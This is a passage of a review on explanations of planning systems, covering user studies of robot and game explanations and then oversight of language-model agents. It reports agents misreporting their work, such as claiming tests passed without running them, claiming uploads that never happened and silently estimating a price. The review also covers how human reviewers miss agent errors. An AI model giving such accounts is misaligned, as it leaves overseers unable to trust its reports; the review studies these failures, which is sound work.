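| Satisfaction | Rate an explanation or choose between two | A false explanation can be convincing. |

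The most direct way to test whether an explanation helps people understand a machine is to have them predict its behavior, spot its faults and repair them. Studies of policy graphs measured how well participants predicted behavior, while studies of goal conflicts measured the value of participants' own plans. Results on one measure often don't carry over to another.

### Preferred explanations that did not improve prediction

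In a study of a robot that joins group conversations, people's preferences did not match how well they could predict the robot's behavior. Each time the robot speaks, it has to decide whom to address and what kind of remark to make. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of program for this in *HiBRIDGE*. A flat program makes a single choice among ten combinations, such as asking the whole group a follow-up question. A hierarchical program decides in stages, for example whether to address one person or everyone, then whether to start a new topic or respond, and then how.

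Both programs are neural networks, so the researchers trained decision trees to imitate them, one for the flat program and one for each stage of the hierarchical program. A language model then turned the path through the trees into an explanation. The target length was the same for both programs, so neither kind of explanation had the advantage of being shorter.

Twenty people watched 14 clips of the robot talking to two others. They rated explanations for six of the clips. Another four clips stopped just before the robot spoke. Participants read an explanation of its next remark with the answer hidden, then guessed whom it would address and how. For the last four, they guessed without an explanation and then compared a hierarchical explanation with a flat one.

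| Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred in direct comparison | 45 of 80 choices | 23 of 80 choices | yes (p = 0.014) |
| Average on a satisfaction scale | 3.59 | 3.34 | no |
| Average on the researchers' own questions | 4.28 | 4.18 | no |
| Correct guesses about the robot | similar | similar | no |

(In the other 12 comparisons, participants accepted both explanations or neither.)

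Participants guessed about as accurately without any explanation. The hierarchical explanations showed a clear advantage only in the direct comparison. The overall ratings don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these explanations were rated more helpful for understanding the robot.

Surprisingly, the explanations did not help people guess, even though each one was about the decision they had to guess. Nigro and colleagues suggest the task was hard because several remarks would have been reasonable at the same moment. The study could also have missed a moderate benefit, because each person made only two guesses with each kind of explanation.

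Another possibility is that the explanations didn't contain the real reasons. In a published explanation for the flat program, the robot asks a follow-up question partly because the conversation had gone on for a while "without becoming repetitive". The path through the decision tree includes the length of an earlier turn and whom the robot last addressed, but nothing about repetition. The language model seems to have added this reason, and anyone who relied on it would have learned a false rule about the robot.

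The study is also a weak test of levels of abstraction. The language model was told to answer the same two questions for both programs and not to use the names of the stages. Participants therefore read two texts with the same layout, and much of the hierarchy was hidden from them.

### Playing Sokoban with more or less detail

Sreedharan and colleagues compared levels of abstraction more directly in their Sokoban experiment. The 28 participants, all students, had to turn on a switch before they could push a box to its destination. They knew which actions were available, but not what these actions did or required. Whenever they tried an impossible action, they received an explanation of why it had failed.

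Fourteen of the students saw the full state of the game, every unmet precondition and the complete planning model. The other 14 saw a simplified version restricted to one unmet precondition, which the program picked at random. If they failed again, the program added the next precondition to those already shown.

| | Abstract explanations | Full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 163.5 s | 200.9 s |
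| Average workload | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Part of the workload due to mental demand | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The workload figures come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings of six kinds of demand. Mental demand accounts for most of the difference between the groups. However, the students with abstract explanations had a higher score for performance (1.7 versus 1.2), and a higher score on this scale normally means people felt less successful. They may have finished sooner without feeling they had done better.

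The paper describes the difference between the groups as significant, but it reports no significance test, p-value or measure of how much students varied. With only 14 people per group, a few slow players could account for much of the 37-second gap. The paper also doesn't report whether anyone reached the five-minute limit.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that abstraction helps people understand a planner. The students played the game themselves, so the explanations taught them its rules. They didn't have to predict what a planner would do or judge whether its plan was good. The result is more relevant to someone learning to operate a machine than to someone supervising one.

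### A teaching platform that hides joint movements

*JEDAI.Ed*, a platform for learning to program robots, hides one level of planning from its users. Students build a plan from blocks such as "pick up the red can", and the software works out how the robot must move each joint. To find out why a step is impossible, the platform uses HELM and a program that checks plans. It then gives the reason in words, for example that the robot can't place a can on the counter because it isn't holding one.

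Karia, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots*, tested the platform with 42 university students who had little or no background in computer science. Half used JEDAI.Ed and half used an older version called JEDAI. After some practice, they had to make a robot deliver several cans in a coffee shop, which took at least 16 instructions. Students with the new platform needed 235 seconds, 20% less than those with the old one. (Four students with the new platform and three with the old one didn't solve the task.)

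Both versions hid the joint movements, so comparing them doesn't show that hiding the movements helped. The new platform differed by explaining several causes of failure instead of one, checking each block as soon as the student connected it, and choosing practice tasks based on the student's earlier mistakes.

The researchers then had another 19 students use the new platform with random practice tasks. These students took about as long as those with the old version, which suggests that the choice of practice tasks produced most of the improvement. They still had access to the new explanations, but these seem to have made little difference to their speed.

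Yet students in the main study rated the new explanations 3.38 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.42 for the old ones. Karia and colleagues tested each group's ratings against a neutral answer of 2, not against the other group's, so the paper doesn't show whether the difference is statistically significant. Still, the results are another sign that people can find explanations helpful without completing a task faster.

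### Separating abstraction from length

*Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), an early study, suggests that leaving information out of an explanation can have drawbacks that completion times don't measure. It examined how explanations affect people's understanding of a program whose mistakes they want to correct. It distinguished between soundness (what an explanation includes is true) and completeness (it covers everything relevant), and found that completeness mattered more. Certain kinds of additional information improved participants' understanding and made them more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort.

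State abstraction makes an explanation less complete without making it false. It could therefore help someone finish a short game while leaving her with a poorer understanding of how the game works. The Sokoban experiment didn't test what students knew afterwards, so it can't rule this out.

The amount of information may also matter less than how it is presented. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares summaries of an AI system's training data with detailed explanations shown either all at once or step by step. Participants found summaries more comfortable. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently lead to better criticism of the data, even though they contained more to criticize. Participants who saw the same details step by step took in much more, and reported about as much mental effort as those who saw summaries. The study covered explanations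 of data rather than plans, but its results fit the case for letting users ask for more detail.

In the Sokoban experiment, abstract explanations were also shorter. To separate the two, researchers could vary them independently. For the delivery robot, they could compare these four explanations of why it didn't go straight to the storeroom:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Voltage** | "23.1 volts; arm needs 24.0." | "The battery is at 23.1 volts right now, and the lifting arm won't work until it reaches at least 24.0." |
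| **Goal** | "You'd have no parcel." | "If I had gone straight to the storeroom as you suggested, I would have come back without the parcel you wanted." |

The likely cause would be length if people did better with both short explanations, and abstraction if they did better with both explanations about the goal. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's test of their two-level method has the same problem as the Sokoban experiment. Nigro and colleagues controlled for length, but their two kinds of explanation barely differed in how abstract they looked.

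### Subgoals and bad advice

Longer explanations did better in a study of an adviser that was sometimes wrong. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022), people ran a restaurant kitchen in a computer game. They moved a chef between stations to gather, cut, cook, plate and deliver food, and each meal was due by a set time. A planner disguised as "Manager Molly" recommended the next action.

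Some participants received only the recommended action. Others also learned which later steps it would make possible, using causal links like those of Seegebarth and colleagues. A third group learned which meal the action was for. These are two of the researchers' examples, slightly shortened:

| Action only | Causal links | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the tomato. | Chop the tomato for the salad, pasta or veggie burger. | Chop the tomato for the salad. |
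| Move to the gather station. | Move to the gather station to move the tomato. | Move to the gather station to prepare the pasta. |

In the first example, both explanations are about meals, but only the subgoal identifies the meal the plan was for. In the second, the subgoal is a more general reason than the causal link. The study therefore changes both the level of the explanation and the information selected for it.

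For half of the people with an adviser, about 15% of its recommendations were bad. The researchers produced each of these by replacing the right action with a random action for a later meal, so it was plausible but would make an earlier meal late. Participants knew that Molly might be wrong.

The 105 participants were divided among seven conditions, including one with no adviser. Each person played a tutorial, a practice game, two games with three meals each, and then a final game without an adviser.

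All three groups with the unreliable adviser followed most of its good recommendations, but people who knew the subgoal avoided more of the bad ones. This suggests that they could tell good advice from bad and were not just less willing to listen. Their advantage was significant in only one of the two games, where they did better than both other groups.

The causal explanations were about as long as the subgoal explanations, and sometimes longer, but didn't seem to help people avoid bad advice. Length is therefore unlikely to be why the subgoal explanations helped more. A more likely reason is that a subgoal shows exactly what was wrong with a bad recommendation. If the salad is due first and Molly recommends chopping a tomato for the veggie burger, the player can see that this is the wrong meal. With the causal explanation, the player would learn only that the tomato could go into any of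 the three meals.

The same explanations might not reveal other kinds of mistakes. If Molly told the player to take the steak off the heat too early "for the steak meal", the explanation would refer to the right meal and the player would have no reason to object. To notice the mistake, the player would need more detailed information, in this case about cooking times. The study therefore shows that subgoals help people notice when a planner is pursuing the wrong subgoal, but not that they help people spot bad advice in general.

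In the final game, players who had received subgoal explanations delivered their meals with less delay than those who had received only actions from the unreliable adviser. This was true even if their own adviser had been unreliable, so the explanations may have taught them something about the task. The paper reports no significant advantage over people who had received causal explanations or had played without an adviser all along. (The test statistics for this game also imply about 74 participants instead of 105, which the paper doesn't explain.)

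In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short clips of the game and chose the text that best helped them understand the chef's next action. They preferred subgoals to causal links, and causal links to actions alone. Here preference matched performance, but the clips showed only good actions, so participants didn't have to judge whether the advice was right.

### Explaining a failure to someone who has to fix it

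A person who spots a mistake often still has to decide what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied this in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, using a simulated Fetch robot that moves objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot gets stuck for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden, too far away or too close to other things. A person has to choose the one correct repair for each cause.

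The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The other 70 watched the robot succeed three times and then tried to diagnose six failures without explanations. They then saw another 12 failures with one of four kinds of explanation, or with none. If the object was hidden, the explanations were roughly as follows:

| Content | Explanation |
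|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Previous and failed actions | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one. |
| Previous and failed actions, and cause | The robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one because it is hidden from view. |

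Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than those that didn't, as expected, since they contain the answer. For choosing a repair, explanations that included the cause and explanations that mentioned the previous action were both better than no explanation. However, the paper reports no significant advantage for explanations with a cause over those without one.

An earlier paper on the same problem, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), reports that people chose the right repair more often when the explanation named the cause than when it named only the failed action. The evidence for this advantage is therefore mixed, but the later study had 13 to 15 people in each condition and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

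Whether people could see the problem may also matter. When the cause wasn't visible, such as an error in the robot's navigation software, people chose repairs significantly better with the fullest explanation than with none. When the cause was visible, such as a box blocking the object, none of the explanations had a significant effect on repairs, perhaps because people didn't need to be told. The one that came closest (p = 0.073) described the previous and failed actions without giving the cause.

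A robot can't always name the right cause of a failure. The researchers trained a neural network in the kitchen to write the fullest kind of explanation, then tested it in a simulated office. Ten versions of the network gave exactly the right explanation about 82% of the time on average across the six causes of failure. Some errors would matter to a person doing the repair, such as confusing an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others.

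In a second study, 41 people diagnosed failures in the office. Those given the network's explanations identified causes much better than those given none, but their advantage in choosing repairs fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). They did not differ significantly from people given the researchers' own explanations. Groups of 12 to 15 people are too small, however, to support Das and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of explanation were equally effective. The researchers had also picked the best of the ten networks by its results on the same office failures used in the study, so it may do worse in a new building.

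### Does a repair need a cause that the user can act on?

These results suggest that someone who has to fix a problem needs to know the cause at a level where she can act on it. She can tell from "The object is hidden from view" that she should move whatever is in front of it. "The robot could not find the object" leaves her to work out why, and an error code from the vision software might mean nothing to her.

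The failure study tested only part of this rule. It compared explanations with and without a cause, but every cause was one that an ordinary person could understand and act on. The researchers avoided technical descriptions such as "localization mismatch with odometry", which means that the robot's estimate of its position disagrees with its wheel measurements. The study therefore can't show that understandable causes work better than technical ones.

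The restaurant game fits the rule in a slightly different way. The player mainly decides which meal to work on next, and the subgoal explanation gives her information at that level. The causal explanation often describes the next small step, which doesn't help her choose between meals. But the researchers also introduced all the mistakes at the level of meals, so the best level for the explanation could depend on where the mistake is, on what the player can change, or on both.

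The Sokoban results are also consistent with the rule. A student who learns that the switch has to be on can turn it on, and reading the rest of the planning model wouldn't change what she should do next. But the students with full details could also find the unmet precondition, so the difference may have been in how long that took them.

In the failure study, everyone chose from the same repairs, but a direct test would have to vary which repairs are available. Suppose the delivery robot stops in the lobby because its battery is too weak to move it. A passer-by can push it to the dock, so she needs to know that the battery is low. A technician can replace a worn battery, but he needs to know the voltage to tell whether it is worn or just hasn't charged. Someone waiting upstairs can only collect the parcel herself, so she only needs to know that the robot isn't coming. If researchers gave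 all three explanations, at the same length, to people with each of these options, the rule predicts that the best explanation would change with the option.

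## Applying these methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to decide what to do. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that can search for flights, edit files or make payments. In the conversational system by Fouilhé and colleagues, language models only translated between the user and a formal planner. In an agent, the language model makes the plan itself, usually in ordinary text, and many of the explanation methods for planners can't be used without changes.

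### What the planning methods need

Most of these methods need an explicit model of the actions. A tool usually comes with a description of its purpose and inputs, but rarely with a complete list of its preconditions and effects. The language model may have learned many of these in training, but a program can't find and remove individual facts in a language model the way HELM does in a planning model.

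The methods also assume that the machine settles on a plan before it acts. Agents write plans but often depart from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. They found a usable plan in fewer than half of the sessions, and on average the agents left 28% of the planned steps undone. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that when agents announced a hierarchical plan, they consistently kept little of its structure as they worked.

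An agent may produce more than one plan, which can make it unclear which one to explain. In 535 of the coding sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the two overlapped little (an F1 score of 0.275 out of 1). The task list typically came early and described the work at the level of the user's request. The prose plan came after the agent had read some code and covered the next few steps at the level of that code.

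How well an agent follows its plan also depends on the level at which the plan is described. *From Plan to Action* (2026) checks programming agents against four phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the problem, patching it and validating the patch. An agent could go through all four phases in order and still change every step it had planned within them.

Finally, the methods need a way to test a foil, the alternative the user suggests. A planner can simulate it in its model. A coding agent can sometimes try another fix on a copy of the files, but a travel-booking agent can't buy a ticket just to test whether buying it would be a mistake.

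### A trip to Vienna

In an invented example, a user has a meeting in Vienna at 10:00 on Tuesday and asks an agent to book her journey. The agent books a night train that arrives at 8:00. She had expected an early flight that lands at 9:00, so she asks why it didn't book that. The agent could give several kinds of answer:

| Answer | What would support it | Does an ordinary agent have this? |
|---|---|---|
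| "I booked the night train as part of getting you to Vienna." | A stored task tree | Yes, if the software saved the tree before the booking |
| "The flight lands at 9:00 and costs €90." | A search result in the log | Yes, if the agent searched for flights |
| "You would have been late." | Times and rules for a journey the agent didn't book | No |
| "No flight would have got you there on time." | A search through every alternative | No |

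The third answer might well be true. If it takes 15 minutes to leave the plane and 50 minutes to reach the meeting, she would arrive at 10:05. But a language model can write "you would have been late" without looking up either number. A good model may guess correctly most of the time, but she can't tell from the sentence whether this guess is correct.

The task tree is more reliable because it describes only what the agent did, not what would have happened otherwise. But it has to date from before the booking. If the agent writes the tree only when asked, it may produce an account that fits the ticket but has little to do with how it chose the train.

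She also has to recognize the tasks in the tree. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) suggests a way to test this. It compares language models' plans for web tasks with subgoals written by people, and counts the subgoals each plan leaves out and the steps that match no subgoal.

### Supplying the missing model

One solution is to use the language model as an interface to a formal planner. An engineer writes down the travel times and the rule that the user has to arrive by 10:00. The language model translates her question, and the planner calculates that the flight would get her there five minutes late. In the framework by Fouilhé and colleagues, the translator can also return nothing when her question matches no type that the system supports, which is safer than answering a different question.

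She can then trust that the flight fails in the engineer's model. She still has to check that the system understood her question and that the numbers are right. If passengers usually leave the plane in 5 minutes, she would arrive at 9:55 and the answer would be wrong. An engineer also has to build such a model for every kind of task, which is hard for an agent that can use any website.

An explicit task network requires less preparation. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to direct a team of agents. A language model divides up the tasks during execution, so the system has no library of methods written by an engineer. The model divides a task only once the results that task depends on are available. For the Vienna trip, the system might first find out which connections exist and then decide how to compare them. A controller assigns each task at the bottom of the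 network to worker agents. Once every part of a task has finished, the system combines their results into a result for the whole.

Because this network controls who does what, it is better evidence than a plan that the agent can ignore. The user can trust it to show which subtasks the system assigned and which results each subtask had to wait for. She can't infer that another approach would have failed, because the subtasks have no formal preconditions or effects. The system checks only that the subtasks cover the whole task and that no subtask ends up waiting for itself.

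The network can also look more successful than it was. A task counts as completed even if it didn't resolve its question, and later tasks use whatever it found. If the whole network fails to solve the problem, the system builds a new one and keeps a summary of the evidence, so a user who sees only the final network won't learn about the failed attempt. Deng and colleagues report 89.73% accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-research questions, which is 2.45 percentage points higher than a comparable team of agents without an explicit network. They didn't test how well people understand the system.

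The language model could also write the planning model in a formal language such as PDDL, the usual one for planning. A program could check that the planning model contains no formal errors, that plans known to work succeed in it, and that plans known to fail don't. During execution, the program could compare each action's predicted effects with what happened. These checks can find mistakes, but they can't show that the planning model is complete.

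The mistakes that matter depend on the answer the user is given. If the language model omits the travel time from the airport to the meeting, its planning model is too permissive, and the early flight may wrongly appear to work. But a flight that fails even in this model would also fail in a correct one, for the same reason that failures carry over from state abstractions. An invented restriction, such as a rule that passengers must wait two hours after landing, is a more serious danger when the answer is "that would have failed." Before trusting that answer, the user should therefore see which restriction ruled out her suggestion and where it came from.

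### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

A person can also make up for the missing model by reviewing the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans had up to three levels of numbered steps. One group of participants could edit the plan, a second could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

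Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the group that couldn't change anything. The trust figures follow from the paper's calibration scores.

| Task | Quality of the plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
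| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

At least 79% of people trusted every plan, whether it nearly always worked or never did. The researchers suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look plausible.

Their measure of calibrated trust partly obscures this result. It counts trust as justified if the plan was perfect and unjustified otherwise, regardless of the outcome. Trust in the credit card plan therefore counted as unjustified, although the assistant usually succeeded, while trust in the Japan plan counted as justified, although the assistant nearly always failed. It failed mostly because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people couldn't have foreseen from the plan.

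Editing the plan helped in one task but hurt in others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. When people could edit this plan, the success rate rose from 0% to 10–13%. But editing made all three perfect plans worse on average, and success in setting alarms fell from about 90% to about 80%.

Checking individual actions worked better for the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the success rate, and both made the work more demanding. The assistant used GPT-3.5, and current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But reviewing plans has a limit that applies to newer agents too, because errors can occur after planning. In the study, about a third of the perfect plans still led to a wrong result for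 this reason.

Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. The assistant gave everyone the same initial plans, so the study doesn't show whether shorter plans would have made people more or less careful.

### Editing plans at different levels

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the level at which people could edit a plan. Thirteen people at an industry research lab corrected faulty plans for a team of agents. Each plan was shown as a diagram of connected steps. The basic version of the editing tool let them change single steps and connections or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced version also let them merge or split steps and give feedback on a selected part of the plan.

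Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic version, although merging and splitting took less mental effort than making the same changes by hand. Ten preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and looked for failures. Both groups examined intermediate results carefully at first, but as they got tired they accepted anything that looked plausible. The studies lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and someone who supervises agents all day might tire in the same way.

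A language model can damage a plan while carrying out a good correction. In a separate test on math problems, the model had to fix a faulty plan by following an instruction. The revised plan gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. The difference was especially large when a step was missing (86% against 13%) or when parallel steps had to be merged (76% against 2%). The comparison is biased toward rewriting the whole plan, because the instructions for whole-plan rewrites named the exact steps to change. Even so, someone who corrects one part of a plan should check that it still fits the rest.

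*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people can repeatedly ask an agent for corrections automatically, without paying attention. Its study of programming agents therefore measures where people look and how well the task turns out, as well as what they type. The study includes some silent failures to test whether people start checking without a prompt.

### How much of the agent's work to show

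*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the level of detail. Its three studies, each with 12 technology workers, used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants found this display long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

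The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct, and could open the full record.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 s |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 525 s |

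People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps, such as looking up the ticket prices and adding them together, without showing that the agent made up one of the prices. The specification lists such an assumption separately. The researchers asked different questions about each kind of summary, so the questions could account for some of the difference. The summaries also contained different information, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

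In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant actions. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the full record alone. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments therefore came from accepting more of the right answers.

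The new display made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the full record alone. The paper also reports that people found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds against 271), but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

Green check marks next to the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the specifications by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed it as met.

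### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's summary of its own work can be incomplete or false, and a more detailed summary isn't necessarily more accurate. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent reported that it had added three items to the cart for a food order. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two items.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with automatically recorded logs. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct little of the log (an average F1 score of 0.20).

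The first figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover only 7% of the actions. If an agent made thirty edits and accurately reported "I updated all the tests," it would get credit for only one edit, so this measure can't distinguish a good abstraction from a misleading omission.

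False claims are a clearer problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another claimed to have uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. The sample contained only claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this result doesn't show that agents invent most of what they report. The researchers also had a language model judge the claims, but its judgments agreed poorly with the human coding and were too lenient towards the agents, so they drew no conclusions from its overall figure.

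They also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55), so a user would hear about the work the agent had intended to do. Part of this correlation could come from the method, since both measures use the same log. For example, if the program failed to recognize an edit in the log, the log would look less like both the plan and the report. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, report and log, but this wouldn't remove such errors.

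A coarser report makes these problems harder to notice. If the travel agent writes "I searched for trains but not for flights", the user can see what is missing, but if it writes "I compared the options and chose the best one", she will probably assume that it considered the flight.

A log can show what an agent did but not why, so an agent's report could match every logged action and still give a false reason for it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which language models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. They can't tell from their own data how common this is among coding agents, because only 670 sessions contained any recorded reasoning, with a median length of 40 characters.

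### Building summaries from recorded actions

A program can avoid some of these errors by building the summary from the log, as in robot narration. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) describes a program that divides recordings of people using presentation software into named subgoals. It starts a new subgoal when, for example, the user moves to another page or switches from navigating to entering data. Four keystrokes in a row might become "open the text box tool".

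The summaries in their experiment were for agents that had to carry out similar tasks. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, agents succeeded 76.7% of the time without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list of actions and 90.7% with subgoals. The significant difference is between subgoals and no demonstration. Across all 85 tasks, subgoals did better than the flat list on three and worse on one, which could easily be due to chance. No people read the summaries, so the experiment provides no evidence about which format a person would understand better.

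*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) presents MAP, a system that translates recordings of people and agents using computers into descriptions at several linked levels. These descriptions agreed closely with ones made by hand. Coarse descriptions can hide differences in behavior, as blind and sighted users navigated differently but looked increasingly similar at higher levels. Because the levels are linked, someone who notices an odd step in a summary could look up the actions behind it.

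Such a summary can still give an action the wrong name, and it includes reasons only if the software recorded them. But it doesn't depend on the agent's claim that something happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the agent's report alongside its plan and log, and marking any claimed result that no recorded action verified. For the trip to Vienna, "I booked the night train" would link to the booking. "You would have been late with the flight" would carry a warning if the agent had never looked up the travel time from the airport to the meeting.
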